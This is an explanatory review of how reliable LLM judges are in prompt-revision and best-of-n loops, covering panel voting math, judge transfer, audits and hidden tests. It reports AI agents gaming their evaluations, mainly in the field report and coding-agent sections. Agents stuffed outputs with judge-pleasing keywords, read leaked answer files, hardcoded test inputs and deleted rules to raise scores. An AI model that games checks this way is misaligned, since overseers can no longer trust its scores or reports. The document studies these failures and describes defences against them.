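Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, tested whether gains made with one judge carry over to another. Over six rounds, their loop revised the prompt for answering Swiss law exam questions, using feedback from either the lenient Qwen3-32B or the stricter DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored answers to 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gain over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

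| Model answering | Qwen's score, prompt tuned with Qwen | Qwen's score, prompt tuned with DeepSeek | DeepSeek's score, prompt tuned with DeepSeek | DeepSeek's score, prompt tuned with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +5.45 | +2.31 | +3.40 | +7.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +1.00 | +2.79 | +3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +6.51 | +3.21 | +4.72 | +3.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +5.77 | +5.97 | +12.06 |

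Every prompt tuned with one judge also raised the other judge's scores, so the gains did not come only from one judge's quirks. Surprisingly, DeepSeek scored the results of tuning with Qwen higher than the results of tuning with itself in three of four cases. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the judges' feedback. Qwen's feedback was mostly about omissions, which led to flexible prompts that suited many questions, while DeepSeek's was mostly about things that should not have been there, which led to narrow prompts full of details from particular cases.

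The recommendation to tune with lenient judges is based on only two judges, which is too few to separate the effect of leniency from that of their other differences. It also applies only to feedback, not to deciding when to stop.

Yang and colleagues found a similar carry-over in AI peer review. Revisions aimed at one reviewer also raised other reviewers' scores, and the effect was larger within a model family than across families. A gain that survives a change of judge may therefore come from a real improvement or from a weakness both judges share. In the law experiment, the researchers read ten of the most improved answers and found the legal analysis more detailed, but all ten were also longer.

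Sometimes the new judge is a newer version of the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three models on the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% were not in the older version's. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments might not notice that most of the scores were identical.

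A loop that accepts drafts above a fixed score could become stricter, looser or nearly random after a routine update to the judge. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 test calls on a fixed set of examples before switching to the new version. If only the average score has moved, the developer can adjust the threshold. If the ranking of the examples has changed, the drafts need new scores, and if nearly all scores are the same, the developer shouldn't use the new judge.

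### How much does a second judge add?

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong drafts, and a draft passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, 4% of wrong drafts pass. If the same drafts fool both judges, 20% pass and the second judge adds nothing. In general, if each judge accepts a share $f$ of wrong drafts and their verdicts on those drafts have a correlation of $\phi$, the share that both accept is

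$$f^2 + \phi f(1-f).$$

The next table applies this to the earlier generator that is right 30% of the time. Each judge accepts 90% of correct drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and the correlation is the same for both kinds of draft.

| Correlation | Wrong drafts that both accept | Correct drafts that both accept | Precision ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 81% | 90% |
| 1/3 | 9% | 84% | 79% |
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 66% |

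A correlation of about a third between judges' errors is realistic. Zhou measured values between 0.29 and 0.38 for three judges from different model families on wrong answers to maths problems. At that level, a second judge is well worth having, but it brings only about half the improvement it would if the judges' errors were independent.

Further judges add less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent votes a panel is worth. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number is

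$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

As the number of judges $k$ grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches $1/\bar\phi$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

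People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall. A test closer to what a loop requires, in which judges chose the better of two answers, also gave about two effective votes.

On three sets of language questions, the panel scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because a developer needs labelled examples to know which judge is best. On the first set, the average judge scored about 67.5%, so the panel would have protected a developer from an unlucky choice. A developer with labelled examples could do about as well or better by using them to choose one judge.

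A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel beat every member. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than giving an existing model a new prompt.

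Letting judges debate is less promising than letting them vote. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often judges gave inconsistent verdicts on pairs of answers. Panels of three models were inconsistent 2% to 13% less often than their best member. When several copies of the small model Qwen3-4B debated in different roles, the share of inconsistent verdicts on easy pairs rose from 13% to 33%. Debate helped a larger Qwen model on hard pairs, reducing the share from 65% to 52%. These figures measure only consistency, and judges with the same blind spot can consistently give wrong verdicts.

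### When more votes lower precision

Some systems accept a draft only if every judge approves it, as *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) does with database queries. Others use a majority vote, and adding more votes can then make the accepted drafts worse.

Iyengar's October 2026 study gives the exact condition. Let $T_k$ be the probability that a majority of $k$ verdicts accepts a correct draft, $F_k$ the same probability for a wrong draft, and $p$ the share of drafts that are correct. The precision ceiling is

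$$\frac{pT_k}{pT_k + (1-p)F_k},$$

and it is lower with $k$ verdicts than with one exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Voting hurts if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong drafts by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This can happen because a majority vote is more likely than a single judge to return the verdict that most judges favor, even when that verdict is wrong.

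In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong drafts are persuasive, and each of these has a 75% chance of being accepted in a single verdict. The other wrong drafts each have a 5% chance. A single verdict therefore lets through 47% of wrong drafts on average. With a very large number of votes, every persuasive draft passes and the others fail, so the share of wrong drafts accepted rises to 60%. If the judges always accept 90% of correct drafts and always reject the other 10%, voting doesn't change how many correct drafts pass. For a generator that is right 40% of the time, voting then lowers the precision ceiling from 56% to 50%.

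The result is different if the judges are divided about correct drafts. If each verdict has a 60% chance of accepting a correct draft, a vote over many verdicts accepts every correct draft. The ceiling then rises from 46% to 53%, but more wrong drafts also pass.

Iyengar found both patterns in real data, sending each request for a verdict to one of eight language-model judges at random. The judges assessed answers to competition maths problems from MATH-500 and graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

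| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers, nine verdicts relative to one | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers, nine verdicts relative to one | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Problems on which nine verdicts changed the ceiling | lower on 61% | higher on 86% |
| Change in success rate | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding judges mostly repeated the same mistake. The extra verdicts did little harm, but they didn't help. On GPQA, wrong answers were less likely to be accepted by a majority of judges.

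Each verdict also uses computing power that could go to more drafts. When a verdict took as much computing power as a draft, always asking for nine verdicts scored 3.8 points lower on GPQA than the best split of the compute budget, and always asking for one scored 2.6 points lower. The best number was therefore in between.

More elaborate ways of combining judges can fail too. Weaver, a method that merges the scores of many weak judges into one, selected correct answers for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with roughly 81% for judge votes. On GPQA it reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single verdict. A developer therefore needs a few labelled examples from the actual task to know whether a combination helps.

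### Errors learned against one judge can fool a panel

Judging accurately is harder for a panel when a search has already found one judge's weaknesses. Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) studied this with groups of reward models. According to Zhou's summary of their work, these groups reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Zhou's own July 2026 experiment used prompted judges but tested training rather than revision. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths problems and judged its own answers without an answer key. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Accuracy was low because the answer format left little room for reasoning.

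The next table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after training.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Strict panel: all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

The 55% comes from one training run, and the average over three runs was 65%. Llama and Gemma were not used in the training, but both accepted more wrong answers after it. Based on the published rates, about 31% of the answers that passed the panel were right before training, and 23% after it. About 20% of all answers were right after training, so the panel's approval had become very weak evidence that an answer was right.

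Correlation between the judges' errors explains only part of this. If the three had made independent errors at the rates in the table, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% after it. The larger problem after training was that the other judges each accepted wrong answers more often, because the answers had been written to get one judge's approval.

Zhou then trained the model against the whole panel. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, while the model's accuracy did not change. A larger Qwen model that was not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%, so the errors that fooled the panel were not specific to it.

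Training optimizes against a judge much more strongly than a few rounds of revision do, so these percentages don't predict what a revision loop would do. But Zhou found a similar inflation without training, using best-of-n on 120 programming problems. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true pass rate. When the judge picked from 16 programs, the gap was 59 points, although the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A judge from the same family with nearly five times as many parameters still had a gap of 38 points.

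Changing how the judge worked helped more than adding judges. On the maths problems, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1%, even though it could see the answer it was judging. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. In the programming test, it cut the larger judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but raised the smallest judge's from 59 to 64. It also requires an answer the judge can compare with its own, which essays and summaries don't have.

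### A new judge in each round

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have rotated judges between revision rounds and compared the results with those from a fixed judge. The case for rotation is inferred from studies of judge panels and of transfer between judges.

Two existing methods are related, but neither tests a change of judge during revision. *CyclicJudge* (2026) rotates judges across the items of a benchmark so that differences in leniency cancel out. This produces more stable rankings while using only one judge per item, but it involves no revision. Vats and colleagues used a fresh AI review in every round of revision, but the same system wrote each review, so only the context changed.

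Rotating judges should help when the next judge penalizes a quirk that the previous one rewarded. In the bus timetable example, suppose the first judge rewards confident wording, while the second has read the memo and penalizes unsupported claims. The second judge's feedback would call for restoring the caveat about the school holidays. But if the second judge ignores tone and rewards bullet points, the summary stays overconfident and gains bullet points. A loop that keeps every revision can collect the quirks of several judges instead of cancelling them.

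When judges have opposite preferences, revising for one may also undo revisions made for another. Elganayni and colleagues saw a related problem when they tuned a prompt on the lowest score from three judges. The panel's score rose by only 0.8 points. The score from Qwen rose by 1.0 and the score from DeepSeek fell by 0.8, much worse than when they tuned with either judge alone. They attributed this to conflicting feedback, but they tested the panel with only one answering model.

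The stopping rule matters even more. Suppose three judges review the earlier draft, which has a flaw the generator can't fix. Each judge has a 20% chance of missing the flaw and never changes its verdict on it. The table shows how likely the draft is to pass.

| Rule | Judges' errors are independent | Judges' errors coincide |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed judge | 20% | 20% |
| Three judges in rotation, stop at the first acceptance | 49% | 20% |
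| All three must accept the same draft | 0.8% | 20% |

If the judges' errors are independent, rotating three judges and stopping at the first acceptance is worse than using a single judge, because any one of the three can wrongly accept a flawed draft. A rotating loop should therefore end only when the other judges have also accepted the final draft, although this means rejecting more good drafts.

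Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare when the judge changes. If one judge scores everything a point higher than the others, a program that keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to keep one that judge scored. Having the same judge score both the old and the new version in each round avoids this.

Even a well-designed rotation would do little about errors that all the judges share. A later judge may object to an edit that exploits one judge's quirk, but none will object to an edit that exploits a shared error, so over many rounds the loop may select for edits of the second kind. Zhou's training against a panel suggests this, though it applied far more optimization pressure than revision does.

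A fixed judge may do little damage in the first place. Zhang and Yang ran a six-round revision loop on 40 research proposals. The judge had no memory of earlier rounds, and a model from another family did the rewriting. Scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations when the judge marked the final versions afresh. For 20 of the proposals, the researchers also ran a loop with only a general instruction to revise. Judges outside the loop rated the revisions that followed the judge's feedback 0.06 standard deviations higher than those that followed the general instruction, a difference that could be due to chance.

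That experiment found no sign that the loop had exploited its judge, and the data rule out a judge-specific gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more. Smaller effects are still possible, and the outside judges may have shared errors that went undetected because no people graded the proposals. In a loop like this one, with a fresh context in each round and mild rewriting, rotating judges would have had little to correct.

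Rotating through every available judge also leaves none outside the loop to score the final output. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a system for translating classical texts, reserves a separate judge for this. A Gemma model from the same family as the generators judges whether a draft needs another round, and GPT-4o-mini scores each finished translation once. The system checks at startup that the two judges come from different families, and it reports only GPT-4o-mini's scores as results.

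## How can one tell whether a higher score is real?

A second judge may share the first one's errors. To find out how much of a gain is real, a developer therefore has to test the judge on the choices it will make, and then compare its scores with an independent measure while the loop runs.

### Overall agreement with people is the wrong test

Developers often test a judge by having people score a few hundred answers and measuring how closely the judge's scores correlate with theirs. A judge can do well on this test and still be useless in a revision or resampling loop. Suppose people give every answer to an easy request 8 or 9 out of 10, and every answer to a hard request 3 or 4. If a judge gives all the easy ones 9 and all the hard ones 4, its scores correlate almost perfectly with people's, but they can't show which of two answers to the same request is better.

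*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compares GPT-5's scores with reference scores supplied with the data for 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each request from 0 to 100. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but only 0.27 within requests, that is, after subtracting each request's average from its scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same request tied.

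Differences between requests accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. If $r_b$ is the correlation between the requests' averages and $r_w$ is the correlation within requests, the overall correlation is

$$r = r_b\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + r_w\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}.$$

With $r_w$ at 0.27, the second term is only 0.06. If GPT-5 had been unable to tell apart answers to the same request but otherwise unchanged, its overall correlation would still have been 0.41.

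### Measuring recovery

Recovery tests the choice itself. Let $Q_{\text{judge}}$ be the average true quality of the drafts the judge picks, $Q_{\text{random}}$ the average for a random pick and $Q_{\text{best}}$ the average for the best draft in each pool. Then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}.$$

Landesberg describes four drafts with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so choosing with a perfect judge would improve quality by 0.16 on average. The table shows the gain from choosing with other judges.

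| Judge's top score goes to | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| the best draft | 0.90 | 100% |
| the best two, tied | 0.80 | 37% |
| all four, tied | 0.74 | 0% |
| the second-best draft | 0.70 | −27% |

Picking the second-best draft is worse than picking at random here, because a random pick has a one-in-four chance of getting the outstanding one.

On the 5,000 requests, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 of the requests.

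| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within requests | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does, so it may still help a developer choose between them. But it is a poor predictor of how much of the available gain the developer will get from the chosen judge.

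The result also depends on which drafts are in the test. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, the overall correlation for the same judge, GPT-5, rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%. A useful test therefore needs drafts as close in quality as those the loop will produce. A small pilot came closest, using four fresh drafts from one generator for each of 24 requests. The overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. Because the pilot had so few requests and took its reference scores from a stronger model, the 2.2% is a reason for caution rather than a reliable estimate.

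### Comparing drafts directly

Asking the judge which of two drafts is better removes most of the ties. In Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs of answers, direct comparison cut the tie rate from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where GPT-5's separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, its direct comparisons were right 78.5% of the time.

The gain did not carry over to choosing among four drafts by comparing all six possible pairs. On 100 requests, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% by comparing drafts and 26.2% by scoring each one. On 40 requests, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% by comparing and 79.8% by scoring. Both GPT-5 figures are far above its 21% on the full set, which shows that a recovery figure from one small sample is a poor guide to the figure for another. A developer has to run the test with the same number of drafts and the same selection method as the real system.

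Judges are also less consistent when drafts are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* showed 13 judges each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts disagreed. In the easy set, the six answers to each question came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as in best-of-n.

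| Who judged | Inconsistent verdicts, easy set | Inconsistent verdicts, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions, and a different person judged each order, so they measure disagreement between people rather than one person's inconsistency. Inconsistent verdicts fell by 16% when the judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair.

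Successive revisions of one text often differ less than independent drafts do, so a judge that seems reliable on first drafts may do no better than chance by the fourth round. The test set should therefore include pairs from late rounds. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, makes the general point that a judge can rank whole systems well and still misjudge the particular changes an agent proposes.

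### Auditing a running loop

Once the loop is running, the most informative number is the gap between the judge's score and an independent measure, taken after every round. For $m$ requests, the gap after round $t$ is

$$g_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[J(x_i, y_{i,t}) - Q(y_{i,t})\big].$$

The growth of the gap, $g_t - g_0$, matters more than its size. A judge that always scores one point too high has a gap of one, but its scores still rise by the right amount. The gap is meaningful only if the two measures use the same scale and criteria.

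In this hypothetical audit, a loop answers 100 randomly chosen requests and revises each answer three times. People score every version out of 10 using the judge's rubric. Each person sees at most one version of any answer and doesn't know which round it came from.

| Version | Loop's judge | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Revision 1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Revision 2 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
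| Revision 3 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 |

The judge's scores rose by 2.2 points and people's by 0.5, so about 23% of the apparent gain was real, but this estimate is rough. If the change in people's scores from first draft to last has a standard deviation of 2 points across the 100 requests, the standard error of the average change is $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$ points. The 95% interval for the real gain is then 0.1 to 0.9 points, or about 5% to 40% of the apparent gain.

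The audit can't show whether the third revision did harm. People's marks fell by 0.2 on average, but if that change has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval with 100 requests runs from −0.5 to +0.1. With 400 requests and the same average fall, it would run from −0.35 to −0.05, which would be fairly good evidence of harm. A developer with only 100 requests could still reasonably stop after the second revision, since the third brought no measurable benefit.

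Other people can then compare the first and last drafts side by side, in random order and without labels or scores. If they prefer the last draft in 60 of the 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, so the result is barely distinguishable from chance. Comparing a middle version can also help, since the engineer who built Anthropic's web design harness regularly preferred one to the final page.

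The audited requests must be a random sample, because choosing cases where the judge seems unsure gives a biased estimate of the gap. Sending those cases to people can still improve the outputs, but it requires a separate sample. Landesberg found that asking the judge for a range as well as a score, and sending the cases with the widest ranges to a better evaluator, captured 26% of the gain that ideal targeting would bring. Sending the cases where the top two scores were closest captured 5%.

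### Keeping some cases out of the loop

Repeatedly revising a prompt can fit it to the requests used during revision, so the developer should hold back some requests for a final test. Scores on small sets of requests are unreliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by more than 8 percentage points on 120 held-out examples. With 24 examples, the 95% margin of error on each score is about plus or minus 19 points.

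Hidden cases also lose their value with reuse. If a developer looks at the hidden results, changes the loop and tests again, the hidden cases start to select what survives. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, limit this by telling the searching agent only whether each attempt beat the best so far. With $n$ hidden cases, a success rate measured at the $j$-th improvement is off by at most

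$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

except with probability $\delta_j$. Here $N_j$ is the number of different patterns of yes-or-no replies that could have led to that improvement. In their main example, with 5,000 cases, up to 50 attempts and a 5% chance of any error across seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The same formula with 100 cases gives 17 and 33 points, so a small hidden set can't guarantee much after repeated use.

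These are worst-case limits, and ordinary search seems to cause less overfitting. Bertran and colleagues had agents develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, and the agents did as well with yes-or-no replies as with full scores. They overfitted seriously when they could read the validation data and were told to do whatever it took to maximise the score. Under those conditions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

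Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, found a similar benefit from withholding scores. Their agents rewrote programs that play Atari games, along with the tests for those programs. Across 35 combinations of model and game, every final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, yet 15 played worse than random moves. The researchers then added a hidden test that compared each new program with the current one, rejected clear regressions and told the agent only "accept" or "reject". On the game Breakout, all six models finished with better programs. Revealing the hidden scores to the agent made the result worse for five of the six, although results varied widely between runs.

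The hidden test was also wrong at times. In one run, the score on it rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while actual performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that keeping a test secret is not enough to make it valid after many rounds of reuse. It is safest to keep a last set of cases unopened until the loop is final.

### A field report on loops that rewrite prompts

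*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt-revision loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code assessment. It is unusually specific about how scores rose without any improvement in the work.

In one compliance task, the reviewing agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and a judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured explanations with certain keywords, so the loop rewrote the agent's prompt to make every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. Wahi could tell that the agent had become no more precise at finding defects because a separate measure of the same work had not changed.

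Another loop revised a judge's own prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the program reading it silently filled in a 3 for every quality. Because the original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, this lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the placeholder version as the best.

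Some agents found the answers in result files from earlier runs, which were still in their workspace. Agents that opened these files scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test, while the same agent scored 68.1% in a clean workspace without tools. The cheating was discovered by accident, because one test case wrongly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no agent would have done without seeing the answers.

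A data-loading error labeled a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent lost marks for correctly reporting the omission, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

### Rewriting the judge's rubric

Wahi first tried to fix the code judge by improving its instructions. The table shows the judge's agreement with the reference ratings for 54 code directories over six rounds.

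| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | score limits for a second kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | explanation before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Only the last change, which made the judge write its explanation before its score, clearly helped. Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than asking it to behave differently. The evidence is thin because the rise from 46.3% to 51.9% is three more exact matches in 54 directories, each round ran once, and a model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the directories.

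Other results conflict with this. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* found that judges were most accurate in five of eight settings when they explained their verdict after giving it rather than before. Landesberg found that asking a judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%. The best order seems to depend on the judge and the task.

### Fixed checks that outrank the judge

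Wahi's eventual solution, a system called PROCTOR, keeps the judge but doesn't let it make the final decision. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a judge reviews the draft. Only a coordinating agent, which follows fixed rules, can run tests or edit the prompt.

Before the judge sees a change, mechanical checks count the added examples and edited instructions, search for text telling the agent to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still produces output in the required format. A change that fails any check is rejected. If the change passes and the judge approves it, the coordinator applies it, reruns the training cases, and keeps the new prompt only if the pass rate has not fallen.

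The system also keeps a fixed set of cases hidden from the other models. Wahi turned the accidental full-stop case into a deliberate technique by planting a *canary*, a case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Wahi counts 13 interventions over about 50 rounds. Six were changes that the judge had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told the agent to use tools, two added too many examples, one was the empty rubric and one was the failed canary. Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught the empty rubric, so the count does not show exactly how many problems the automatic checks caught.

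Several gaps remain:

- The checks catch only what their author anticipated, and a careful cheat could fail the canary on purpose.
- After a rejection, the drafting model gets up to two more attempts and remembers the judge's objections. An accepted draft may therefore be better, or only better aimed at the judge.
- The drafting model's instructions allowed three new examples per round but the mechanical check allowed one, so the system rejected some drafts that had followed the rules.

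Neither the mechanical checks nor a rerun of the cases would have caught the keyword trick. The checks don't cover wording that flatters the judge, and the rerun would have shown a higher pass rate. Held-out cases would not have helped either, since the same judge would have scored them and rewarded the same keywords. They can reveal whether a prompt fits only its practice requests, but only a different measure, such as Wahi's count of defects found, can reveal whether it fits only its judge.

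Wahi's report is one author's account of private systems, all built on one model family. Most results come from single runs, and each test had 9 to 100 cases. The strongest evidence of a real gain comes from the largest test, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one case. Wahi also never ran the same loop with and without the fixed checks. The report is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how common they are or how much PROCTOR reduces them.

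### Hidden tests for coding agents

Independent measurement is easier for code, because people can test a program in ways the agent never sees. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, used such hidden tests. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up 43 small programs for graphics processors, guided by how fast each program ran in isolation. The hidden test measured the speed of a full neural network training run that used the program. A second set of ten optimization problems had visible and hidden test cases.

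In 73.8% of the graphics runs and 46.8% of the others, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

Asking the agents to review their own history for signs of reward hacking had mixed results. Reviews after a random 15% of steps lowered the rate on graphics problems from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not lower it. Reviews after every visible improvement lowered the graphics rate to 59.1% but raised the rate on the other problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

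The researchers call every such case reward hacking, which is too broad because a genuine speed-up of one small program may make no difference to a long training run that spends most of its time on other code. The growth between steps 10 and 100 is more informative than the totals, although it could also include genuine gains that were too narrow to matter.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same team, shows a similar problem. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked features in combination. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower and varied widely. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. More search did not reliably close the gap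 between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that a Claude model had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the hidden-test failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs. The compiler was written without using these tests, so the 14.5-point gap can't be a result of gaming the visible ones. It arose because the hidden tests were more demanding. A gap is therefore evidence of exploitation only if it grows during the search, or if someone reads the code and finds that it games the tests.

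Longer search does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured reward hacking on 38 graphics-programming cases outside the benchmark that guided the search and found that it declined over successive versions of the agent. The experiment does not identify which changes caused the decline.

### Validation has to be repeated

A test of the judge can become outdated even if the judge never changes. Dietz argues this in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026) about search engines and systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Researchers test a judge by comparing its assessments with people's on output from current systems. Developers then build similar judges into new systems, which often improves those systems by human standards too. But the new systems produce whatever such judges score highly, so the earlier agreement with people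 no longer shows that the judge can evaluate them.

Dietz illustrates the circularity with an older search method. If its own top 20 results defined which documents were relevant, the method would get a perfect score, whatever its real quality. Dietz thinks panels, hidden labels and varied prompts protect against this only temporarily, because developers can build them into their systems too. Each evaluation cycle therefore needs fresh human judgments of current outputs.

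The paper is a short argument without a new experiment, and its claim that people differ from other safeguards is easy to overstate. A loop that receives human verdicts every week can adapt to what pleases those people, though the verdicts are slow and expensive, which limits how many times the loop can search against them.

A developer who validated the judge on first drafts has tested it on text no one had optimized, but even a single revision loop returns text written to satisfy that judge. The developer should therefore include final drafts in the validation set and add new ones regularly. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people as the material it evaluates changes. The developer should repeat the test after changing the generator, as with the pilot that sets a cap on revisions, and also when the gap in the regular audit grows.

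### Essays, designs and other work without a fixed check

Parts of an essay or a web page have right answers, even though no program can decide whether the essay is moving or the page is elegant. Before the loop starts, the developer can list what every version must keep. For the bus timetable summary, the list would include the two routes, the six weeks and the school holidays. A program, or a model asked one narrow question per item, can check each revision and reject any that lacks an item, even if the judge scores it higher. This would have stopped the loop at revision 1, the best version of the summary. Dietz recommends the same kind of breakdown into questions that people can inspect, based on material that a model could not have guessed.

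One can test a design by asking people to use it, for example by checking whether five visitors can find the opening hours on a web page. This is a narrow measure of quality, but the judge's taste doesn't affect it.

The rest needs blind comparisons by the intended readers, who should be allowed to answer "no difference." Several readers should judge each pair, because people disagreed on a third of close pairs in the consistency study. Including some drafts revised without the judge's feedback also shows whether that feedback added anything.

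Wahi suggests a partial substitute for fixed checks, in which one model argues for the work, another looks for defects, and any confirmed serious defect caps the score. An essay judge could cap scores in the same way for invented facts or dropped caveats. Wahi has not tested the design, and a model would still have to confirm the defects.
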